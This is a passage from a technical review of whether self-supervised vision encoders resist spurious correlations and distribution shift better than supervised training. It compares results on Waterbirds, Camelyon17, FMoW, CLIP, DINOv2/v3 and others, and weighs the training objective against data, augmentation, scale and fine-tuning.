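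Some design choices affect how far these results generalise. In MNIST-CIFAR, the experimenters augmented the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so both views always contained part of each, whereas ordinary cropping could remove one. In CdSprites, they left out colour distortion, which would have destroyed the misleading feature, so it can't explain the self-supervised methods' advantage. Results also varied widely between these methods. With a retrained head, accuracy on shapes was 91.1% for BYOL and 69.2% for SimSiam.

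### Does a supervised encoder always lose the useful feature?

The large advantage on CdSprites depends on a perfect correlation. When Shi and colleagues lowered r to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, retrained heads recognised the shapes perfectly from both supervised and self-supervised features. A few training images in which colour predicts the wrong shape are apparently enough for a supervised network to learn shape as well.

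*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found the same with supervised networks on images that combine an easy digit with something harder. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a retrained head could recognise the harder part almost as well as a network trained without the digits. Even at 100%, retraining worked well if the harder part was another digit or an item of clothing, but it failed if the harder part was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, a setup that closely resembles the MNIST-CIFAR test.

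They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. A supervised ResNet-50 was 73.8% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% accurate on its worse class when a plain grey background replaced the scene. With no mismatched training images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet labels, so they didn't have to learn what birds look like from Waterbirds alone.

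The argument that supervised training discards redundant features is therefore correct in some extreme cases but usually exaggerated. Most misleading correlations in real data have exceptions, and a supervised network can learn features from these exceptions even if its own head uses those features poorly.

### Tissue slides and satellite images

The results on real images are less one-sided. The next table gives the same three accuracies for the original datasets and for the versions in which place and label are perfectly correlated.

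| Dataset | Encoder | Ordinary images | Shifted images, ordinary head | Shifted images, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Self-supervised | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Camelyon17 | Supervised | 90.3% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, r = 1 | Self-supervised | 87.2% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Camelyon17, r = 1 | Supervised | 84.1% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| FMoW | Self-supervised | 38.7% | 22.3% | 29.6% |
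| FMoW | Supervised | 73.3% | 28.7% | 35.6% |
| FMoW, r = 1 | Self-supervised | 36.2% | 19.7% | 26.9% |
| FMoW, r = 1 | Supervised | 38.0% | 20.4% | 25.7% |

On the original Camelyon17, the self-supervised average was 3.0 points higher than supervised training with a retrained head, but only 1.6 points higher with the ordinary head. The lead also depended on the method, with SimCLR reaching 92.7% and BYOL 89.9%, while SimSiam's 86.7% was no better than supervised training. Results varied by one or two points between runs.

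On FMoW, supervised training was about 6 points more accurate under shift with either head. Shi and colleagues describe it as much more sensitive to shift because s was 37.7 points for the supervised encoder and 9.1 for the self-supervised ones. The supervised encoder could be both more accurate and more sensitive because it started from a far higher accuracy on ordinary images. A low s is useful to someone who needs ordinary test results to predict performance in a new setting, but it doesn't mean the model will make fewer mistakes there.

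Self-supervision fared better against supervised training when the correlation was stronger. At an r of 1, it led by 7.5 points on Camelyon17 and 1.2 on FMoW with a retrained head, according to the paper's tables (10 and 2 in the text). On Camelyon17 it also led by 9.3 points with the ordinary head, so the benefit there didn't depend on retraining. But the supervised result had a standard deviation of 6 points, and BYOL, at 74.8% with a retrained head, was barely better than supervised training. On FMoW with the ordinary head, supervised training stayed slightly ahead.

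Autoencoders had the lowest shift sensitivity on the original versions of both datasets, but they were the least accurate on FMoW, at 22.8% with a retrained head. Shi and colleagues suggest that reconstructing every pixel wastes capacity on fine detail.

### The cost of retraining the head

Retraining the head requires labelled images from the new distribution, which a user may not have. For Camelyon17 and FMoW, Shi and colleagues used 10% of the shifted test set. If a hospital labels some of its own slides and retrains the head on them, its images no longer come from a source entirely unfamiliar to the classifier. Accuracy with a retrained head therefore measures what the encoder has retained, while accuracy with the ordinary head is closer to what a user would get without new labels.

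The new images must also break the misleading correlation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained heads on sets with equal numbers of images from each group, which requires someone to label the background as well as the bird. This raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary supervised network on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. A method that uses the group labels to train the whole network reached 90.6% before its head was retrained and 90% afterward. Most of that method's advantage over ordinary training came from weighting the features better, because its encoder had learned no more about the birds than the ordinary network's encoder had.

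A linear head can largely ignore a feature that the encoder represents. Suppose an encoder represents the digit as +10 or −10 and the photograph as +1 or −1, and both always agree with the label. A linear head with weights w₁ and w₂ separates the classes with a margin of 1 if 10w₁ + w₂ = 1. The smallest weights that do this are 10/101 and 1/101, so the digit contributes 99% of the score. If the digit and photograph indicate different classes in a new image, the head predicts the digit's class.

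Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse this preference in general. Training a linear head with ordinary methods favours small weights. If λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k, and v_k is the head's weight after rescaling every direction to the same variance, the quantity that training keeps small is

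Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

The head therefore favors high-variance directions. *Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling and decorrelating the features before training the head, so that every λ_k equals 1. It needs no labels from the new distribution. With a supervised ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points.

Whitening helps only if the misleading feature has high variance and its correlation with the label has exceptions. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, the misleading feature is five times as large as the useful one and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The formula gives the useful feature a weight of about 0.97 and the misleading one about 0.004. As the agreement approaches 100%, the two features' influence becomes equal, because nothing in the data shows which is misleading.

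*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports Waterbirds results for several transformers, which also show how hard it is to attribute differences in robustness to the training objective. Worst-group accuracy was 50.7% for CLIP, 73.3% for the supervised DeiT, 80.0% for DINO and 96.7% for DINOv2. But Swin, which is usually trained with labels, reached 83.4%, higher than DINO. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than DeiT or DINO, which could account for much of its lead.

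### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

Contrastive training can itself discard useful features. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) say that an encoder *suppresses* a feature if changing the feature's value doesn't change the distribution of the encoder's outputs. They prove that, with unlimited negative examples, the contrastive loss can reach its minimum whether or not the encoder suppresses a given feature.

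The proof assumes that each feature takes a continuous range of values, spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder that represents only colour can then give both views of an image the same vector and still spread the vectors of different images evenly, since two random images almost never have exactly the same colour. This satisfies both alignment and uniformity, so encoding shape as well would not lower the loss any further.

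A lower contrastive loss sometimes came with worse features. Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on photographs with copies of a random handwritten digit placed on top. Across seven encoders with different settings, those with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects in the photographs worse. On artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, encoders with a lower loss also recognised colour better, but shape and texture worse.

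Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they didn't allow for bias in the linear head. That explanation doesn't fit the digit experiment, where the digits were random, so a head couldn't learn a misleading link between digit and object. The results are easier to reconcile if self-supervised encoders keep more information than supervised ones in extreme cases but still favour easy features. In MNIST-CIFAR, heads retrained on self-supervised encoders recognised 99.8% of the digits but only 86.1% of the photographs.

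On the artificial images, lowering the temperature, which gives similar negatives more weight, improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour. If all the images in a comparison share a colour, the encoder can't use colour to tell them apart and learns to ignore it. Robinson and colleagues proposed making the task harder without removing any one feature. Their method subtracts a small number ε from the similarity between an image's two views and adds ε to its similarity with each negative.

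For example, an image might have similarities of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.0 to two negatives. An ε of 0.1 changes these to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5. The encoder has to find further differences to lower the loss again. Training on the average of the ordinary and modified losses improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet-100, it raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

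Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers on features from 47 frozen encoders to predict how an image had been processed, such as how strongly it was compressed. Predictions were most accurate for encoders trained on captions, several of which gave above 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. They were generally least accurate for the self-supervised encoders, which were versions of DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3.

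Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. They recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained supervised networks on the result. The more strongly class and setting were linked, the more information the features carried about compression, and also about resizing and camera make. Self-supervised training has no labels to link with a JPEG setting, but such traces can still help a model match two views of one photograph, so the DINO models were less sensitive but still affected. Adding colour distortion, blur and greyscale conversion to the augmentations for a supervised ResNet-50 also greatly reduced its sensitivity, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%.

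### Can pretraining correct a biased labelled dataset?

Even an encoder with good features needs labels to learn the final task. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't correct bias in the fine-tuning data. The paper distinguishes *out-of-support* shifts, which contain inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, from *in-support* shifts, which only change how common existing inputs are. Night-time photographs are out of support for a model trained on daytime ones. If most training photographs of cats are indoors and most of dogs are outdoors, reversing that pattern is an in-support shift.

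Their theoretical case is logistic regression, where a linear model starts from pretrained weights w_init and gradient descent continues until the training loss reaches its minimum. The final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to every training input)

Suppose a model scores photographs with one weight each for an animal's shape, the background and the darkness of the scene, and every training photograph has a darkness of 0. The gradient for the darkness weight is always 0, so that weight keeps its pretrained value and can help at night. The weights for shape and background end up at values that depend only on the training data, whatever their pretrained values were, so if the background predicts the label in that data, pretraining can't stop the model from using it.

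This result isn't guaranteed to hold for deep networks, but experiments agreed with it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It gave almost none when a tint matched the label in training but not in testing, or when class frequencies changed. Across 55 pretrained models of many kinds, effective robustness was at most 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's, though some of them gained far more on ImageNet-Sketch.

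The experiments with altered images used CLIP and a model pretrained with labels, so they don't directly test self-supervised encoders. Their setup also differs from Shi and colleagues', who pretrained the encoder on the biased images and then froze it. But the results agree on the main point. In MNIST-CIFAR, a self-supervised encoder with a head trained on biased labels classified 51.3% of shifted images correctly.

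Correcting the labelled data may not take many images. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can learn to predict hair colour from gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. This made the model more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA did, even though the small set contained no men. Networks without pretraining also became more robust when trained on edited pairs, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

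Pretraining and retraining the head also helped with different images. On FMoW, a pretrained CLIP encoder with a head retrained on equal numbers of images from each region was more robust than a model with either change alone. It also fixed most of the mistakes that each change had fixed separately.

### Using unlabelled images from the new distribution

If labels from the new distribution are unavailable, unlabelled images can do part of the same work. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, combined contrastive pretraining with *self-training*, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions. Their method has three steps:

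1. Pretrain an encoder with SwAV on unlabelled images from both the original and the new distribution.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled images from the original distribution.
3. Use the classifier to predict labels for the new images, continue training on these *pseudolabels* together with the original labels, and repeat.

They tested this on eight shifts with networks that started from random weights.

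| Training | Average accuracy on new distributions | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| Self-training | 57.0% | 56.8% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Both | 67.6% | 65.3% |

Garg and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining improved on supervised training for FMoW, whereas the self-supervised encoders of Shi and colleagues did worse. Garg and colleagues also included images from the new distribution in pretraining, then by default fine-tuned the whole network with labels. They report average accuracy instead of accuracy in the worst region.

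Without a distribution shift, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%. To explain the difference, Garg and colleagues trained linear heads on the frozen features. Contrastive pretraining mainly raised the best accuracy any linear head could reach on the new distribution, while self-training mainly improved the head trained on the original labels. In Shi and colleagues' terms, pretraining raises acc_o(f, c_o), and self-training reduces the head bias b without new labels.

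A simplified model shows how this can work. Each input has a useful feature, which is always 0.5 times the label y (either +1 or −1), and 20 misleading features, which all equal y in the original data but are random in the new data. A supervised linear classifier that maximises its margin gives each feature a weight proportional to its size. On the new data its score is

0.25y + (the sum of 20 random numbers with variance 1)

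The sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5, far larger than the 0.25, so the classifier is right only about 52% of the time. Pseudolabels this inaccurate provide little useful signal for self-training. Contrastive pretraining amplifies the useful feature relative to the misleading ones, although the features it produces still correlate with both. This makes the first pseudolabels more accurate. Further training on the new images then reduces the weight on the misleading features, because they are random in those images.

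The gain from combining contrastive pretraining with self-training requires including unlabelled images from the new distribution in pretraining. When Garg and colleagues pretrained only on the original images and then applied self-training, average accuracy was about the same as when they used contrastive pretraining on both sets of images without self-training.

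## Does the gain come from the training objective or from the data, augmentations and scale?

Most of the robustness of large self-supervised models to natural distribution shifts comes from their training images and their size, and augmentation explains part of the rest. In the closest available comparison, replacing labels with a self-supervised objective raised average accuracy on four shifted test sets by 1.8 points, and using more varied images and a larger network then added another 11.7 points. The objective still matters indirectly, because it lets researchers train on unlabelled images.

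### Contrastive pretraining on ImageNet

The strongest evidence against an effect of the objective comes from Fang and colleagues, who studied why CLIP is so robust. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses 6. Several differences between CLIP and those models could explain the gap. CLIP learned from more images (400 million), from a different mix of images, and from captions instead of class labels. It also uses a contrastive loss in training and text prompts at test time.

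Fang and colleagues tested the effect of the loss by measuring the effective robustness of ImageNet-pretrained SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV encoders on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The three methods use different augmentations and ways of avoiding collapse, but all had little or no effective robustness. MAE did somewhat better but was still far less robust than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues did not determine why.

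This seems to conflict with the finding that self-supervised encoders lose a smaller share of their accuracy on shuffled or darkened images. But those were relative drops, which can look small just because an encoder's ordinary accuracy is low. Effective robustness adjusts for this. Shuffling and darkening also alter existing photographs, while ObjectNet contains new photographs of objects in unusual positions, so an encoder can retain more information about an altered picture without being any better at recognising a chair lying on its side.

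### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its images

Fang and colleagues then tested whether the captions made CLIP robust. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, so they could train one model on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same images. Both models used a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
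|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The fair comparison is between the caption model and the two label models closest to it in ImageNet accuracy. Linear interpolation between those two predicts that a label model with the caption model's ImageNet accuracy would score about 25.3% on ImageNet-V2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption model scored higher than this only on ObjectNet, so learning from captions gave no general advantage when the images were the same.

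In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues removed almost all the language but kept a more varied set of images. They pretrained a vision transformer with SimCLR on about 15 million Flickr images, without their captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with their full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were well above the line for ImageNet models.

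Contrastive learning on images alone produced a robust classifier with the Flickr images but not with ImageNet. The experiment doesn't show whether the pretraining or the supervised training was responsible, because the labelled images also came from Flickr. Training on the labelled subset from scratch would have separated the two, but without SimCLR pretraining the network reached only about 6% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

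Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied training set. The same argument applies to self-supervised learning, which doesn't need captions.

### Augmentation as a rival explanation

Self-supervised methods usually train with stronger augmentation than the supervised networks they are compared with. A theorem from Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, suggests why this matters. Let D be the distribution of training images and π the distribution from which training draws its augmentations. Applying π to images from D gives the *augmented distribution* D_π, which contains all the cropped, recoloured and blurred images that the encoder sees. In simplified form, the theorem is

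error on D_π ≤ (c/γ) · ( L_align^(1/4) + τ )

Here c is a constant, and L_align is the alignment loss, the average squared distance between the features of two views. The term τ is small if augmentation can make most images of a class look alike, meaning that each class has a large subset in which any two images have some pair of augmented versions within a small distance δ of each other. The theorem requires γ to be positive, and γ is larger when the average features of different classes are closer to perpendicular.

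Contrastive learning therefore does well on new images if their distribution is close to D_π, even if it is far from D. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an encoder trained on grey digits, with random colouring among the augmentations, should learn features that also work for red digits.

The theorem assumes that features have length 1 and can't change abruptly when the image changes slightly. It also assumes that the shift may change which images occur but not which class an image belongs to. "Error" means the squared error of the best linear head for the new distribution, so the result concerns the information in the features, not how well a head trained on the original images performs. The bound is also loose, since with γ fixed, making the alignment loss 16 times smaller only halves the first term.

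The theorem gives contrastive learning no advantage over training with labels. Zhao and colleagues describe contrastive learning as essentially minimising the supervised error on D_π, which a supervised network with the same augmentations does directly. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, supervised networks with SimCLR's augmentations matched SimCLR on degraded images, which fits this reading.

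The alignment loss can also hide failures on rare augmentations, because it averages over all of them. For example, an encoder might give all views of an image the same vector, except that one transformation, used for 1% of views, produces the opposite vector. Opposite vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of 4, and about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such view, so the alignment loss is only about 0.08. Yet no single linear head would work both with and without that transformation. Zhao and colleagues prove that an encoder can have an arbitrarily small alignment loss and still perform very differently under different augmentations. They propose creating several views of each image and aligning the two that are farthest apart. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this improved transfer to other datasets.

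Augmentation also explains much of the difference between self-supervised methods. Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024), in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, trained six of them on ImageNet with five sets of augmentations and measured linear-probe accuracy. Three of the five sets show the pattern:

| Method | Cropping only | SimCLR's augmentations | Multi-crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.6% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
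| BYOL | 65.8% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
| MoCo v2 | 63.2% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| SwAV | 21.4% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| DINO | 49.8% | 62.4% | 78.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 65.1% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

DINO was the worst method with SimCLR's augmentations and the best with multi-crop. Morningstar and colleagues attribute about 5 points of the gap between SimCLR and DINO to augmentation, 2.3 to the larger network, 1.8 to the momentum encoder and 0.3 to the predictor, which leaves almost none of the gap attributable to the loss.

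The 5-point gain from augmentation is an average over the six methods. DINO gained 15.6 points, while the other five gained 2.8 on average. Augmentation and algorithm evidently interact, so no single number describes what augmentation contributes. The study also covers only methods that compare views of an image, with no supervised or masked models, and it measures accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet images. Higher ordinary accuracy usually brings higher accuracy under natural shift, so better augmentations probably help there too, but the study gives no evidence that they lift a model above the trend line.

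### Uncurated images and larger networks

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, varied the objective, the images and the network size almost one at a time. They trained SwAV on a billion random, unfiltered public Instagram images, calling the resulting models SEER. They compared these with SwAV models trained on ImageNet and on ImageNet-22K, a version with about 14 million images and many more classes. They fine-tuned every model on ImageNet before testing it. The last column is the mean of the four shifted test sets.

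| Pretraining | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 0.7 billion | 82.1% | 71.3% | 41.0% | 27.7% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 0.7 billion | 82.9% | 71.8% | 42.8% | 32.0% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| SwAV, ImageNet-22K | 0.7 billion | 83.9% | 73.3% | 47.8% | 37.9% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| SwAV, Instagram | 0.7 billion | 84.5% | 74.7% | 51.0% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
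| SwAV, Instagram | 10 billion | 85.8% | 76.2% | 56.1% | 45.6% | 60.2% | 59.5% |

Switching from labels to SwAV added 1.8 points on average. Changing the images added 7.2 points in two steps, and the larger network added 4.5. These results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that the objective mattered least of the three factors, although they conclude that self-supervised objectives are more robust than supervised ones.

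Even SwAV's 1.8-point gain may not come from the training objective. Most of the gain was on ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy rose by 4.3 points, while ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet improved by only about half a point. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a supervised ResNet-50 with extra augmentations, its accuracy on the same sketches rose by 3.6 points. The networks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but augmentation could plausibly explain most of SwAV's advantage. The SwAV model also had an extra stage of training before any labels were introduced.

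Other self-supervised models trained on ImageNet vary far more than this. On the same four test sets, a BYOL model averaged 51.6%, while a SwAV model with a wide ResNet-50 averaged 45.1%, slightly below the supervised network. The choice of method and network can matter more than whether training uses labels.

The gains from data and size are larger than the rise in ImageNet accuracy alone would predict. Between the second and last rows of the table, ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.9 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts a rise of about 3.2 points on ImageNet-V2, but accuracy there rose by 4.4 points, and on ObjectNet it rose by 15.5. The data step changes both the number of images and what they show. Fang and colleagues found evidence that more images of the same kind don't produce effective robustness, which suggests that variety was more important than quantity.

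Goyal and colleagues also compared how well the models worked for different groups of people. They used each encoder, without fine-tuning, to match photographs of people to the most similar faces in another collection, then checked whether the recorded genders agreed.

| Pretraining | Parameters | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 0.7 billion | 67.5% | 91.8% |
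| SwAV, ImageNet | 0.7 billion | 62.1% | 93.0% |
| SwAV, Instagram | 0.7 billion | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| SwAV, Instagram | 10 billion | 93.9% | 95.8% |

Removing the labels from ImageNet training widened the gap between women and men. Training the same network with the same method on Instagram images, which show people much more often, narrowed the gap from 31 points to 9.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Later self-supervised models are much more robust than SEER in absolute terms. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen encoders using ImageNet, then tested them on shifted images. Their comparison includes Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, which were trained with captions, and Web-DINO, which scales up DINOv2's method to 7 billion parameters without curated data. They also quote published results for ViT-22B, a supervised 22-billion-parameter transformer trained on billions of labelled images.

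| Model | Training signal | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | – | 83.8% | 74.3% | – |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
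| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by 10.0 points on ImageNet-R, 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 12.6 on ObjectNet, although its ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose by only 1.1. It also had the lowest error of all the models tested on ImageNet-C. Perception Encoder slightly outperformed it on every other shifted test set, with the largest gap, 2.1 points, on ImageNet-A. ViT-22B led on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R but trailed DINOv3 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ViT-22B was tested somewhat differently, so small differences between it and the other models mean little.

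These scores show that a model can become very robust without labels or captions in pretraining, but not that the objective caused the robustness. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters to DINOv2's 1.1 billion, and its main dataset is about 12 times as large. Siméoni and colleagues also changed the loss, how they selected the images, how long they trained, and how the network encodes positions. The test images differed in size too. Every model received 1,024 patches, and because DINOv3's patches are larger, its images were 512 by 512 pixels and DINOv2's were 448 by 448.

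Another problem is that a test set meant to be unfamiliar may resemble the pretraining data. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are hard for a network trained only on photographs, but billions of web images include many drawings, paintings and toys. Although the linear head was trained only on ImageNet photographs, the encoder had probably been trained on pictures much like the test images. The same is true of the caption-trained models.

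One experiment isolates the effect of the choice of images. Siméoni and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a model on each of four datasets, running the first training phase for a fifth of its usual length.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected web images | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Selected by clustering, for balanced coverage | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Selected for similarity to existing datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
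| Full DINOv3 mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Choosing images similar to existing datasets mostly raised ordinary accuracy, while balanced coverage mostly raised accuracy on ObjectNet. The differences are small, but they support the idea that variety matters for robustness. Similarly, DINOv2, whose creators selected images for similarity to existing datasets, was better on ImageNet, while the much larger Web-DINO was better on ObjectNet. Curation seems to explain only a small part of DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, since that lead was 12.6 points and the full mixture beat unselected images by only 2.5.

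### Training different objectives on the same images

CLIP is normally trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images and DINO on ImageNet, so comparing the two models also compares their data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same 10 million web images, using the same vision transformer and 20 passes through the data. They then trained linear heads on the frozen features.

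| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published CLIP | 79.5% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 87.3% |
| Published DINO | 76.1% | 65.5% | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP, same images | 65.8% | 53.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| DINO, same images | 66.4% | 53.5% | 92.1% | 86.0% |

When trained on the same images, CLIP lost 12.8 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and DINO lost 12.9. DINO was 1.4 points better than CLIP on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points better on CIFAR-10.1, but CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so the extra 1.8 points could easily be chance. The published CLIP's lead on both shifted sets disappeared, which agrees with the conclusion Fang and colleagues reached with ImageNet images.

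Captions did make a large difference in identifying car models, where CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. Their similar robustness therefore doesn't mean that they learned the same features. The shifts were also mild, since both shifted sets imitate the original datasets. Liu and colleagues didn't report results on sketches or ObjectNet, and they caution that the outcome could differ with billions of images.

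*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) trains encoders with contrastive, reconstruction, feature-prediction and diffusion objectives on the same video collection for 80,000 updates each, then freezes the encoders and trains small heads for each task. This removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between published models, but the study mainly ranks self-supervised objectives against each other rather than testing whether any of them produces more robust models than training with labels.

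Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, compared self-supervised pretraining with supervised training on the same images. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually added one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. They scored each model by dividing its total loss of accuracy across the severity levels by AlexNet's, so a lower score is better. All the models below are vision transformers of the same basic size, and the self-supervised ones were fine-tuned with labels after pretraining.

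| Model | Pretraining images | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | ImageNet | 0.926 |
| ViT, supervised | ImageNet-21K | 0.722 |
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet | 0.669 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.636 |
| DeiT3, supervised | ImageNet | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than a larger labelled dataset does. This is true of DINO and MoCo v3 compared with the plain ViT, but MAE did slightly worse than the ViT trained on more labelled images. DeiT3, which uses a modern supervised training recipe and no extra images, was more robust than all three self-supervised models. The supervised ViT and DeiT encoders differed similarly in the tests on shuffled and darkened images.

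Network size mattered here too. The small version of DeiT3 scored 0.747 and the large one 0.574, a larger gap than the one between DINO and MAE. Dünkel and colleagues point out that part of the gap reflects the larger model's higher accuracy on ordinary images.

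## Does the advantage survive fine-tuning and adversarial perturbations?

Frozen self-supervised encoders are somewhat more accurate on average than supervised ones under adversarial attack, but fine-tuning removes most of the difference. Fine-tuning a good encoder can also give lower accuracy under natural distribution shift than training a linear probe on its frozen features, so results from frozen features may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

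### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on images that resemble the labelled training data, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can lower accuracy on images that don't. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuned networks averaged 59.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for linear probes on the same encoders. On ordinary test images, the fine-tuned networks averaged 85.1% and the linear probes 82.9%.

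In their explanation, fine-tuning normally begins with a random head, so most of the early error comes from the head and not from the features. But gradient descent changes both at once. The features change more for images like the training images than for other images, and the head adapts to the changed features. On a very different image, the features are still close to the pretrained ones, so the head doesn't fit them.

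Kumar and colleagues prove this for a model with a linear encoder B and a linear head v:

prediction = v · (Bx)

For a training input x with target y, a step of gradient descent on the squared error changes B by a multiple of

(y − v · Bx) v xᵀ

If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu is 0 and fine-tuning never changes the feature vector Bu. Fine-tuning does change the head v, which applies to every input, including u.

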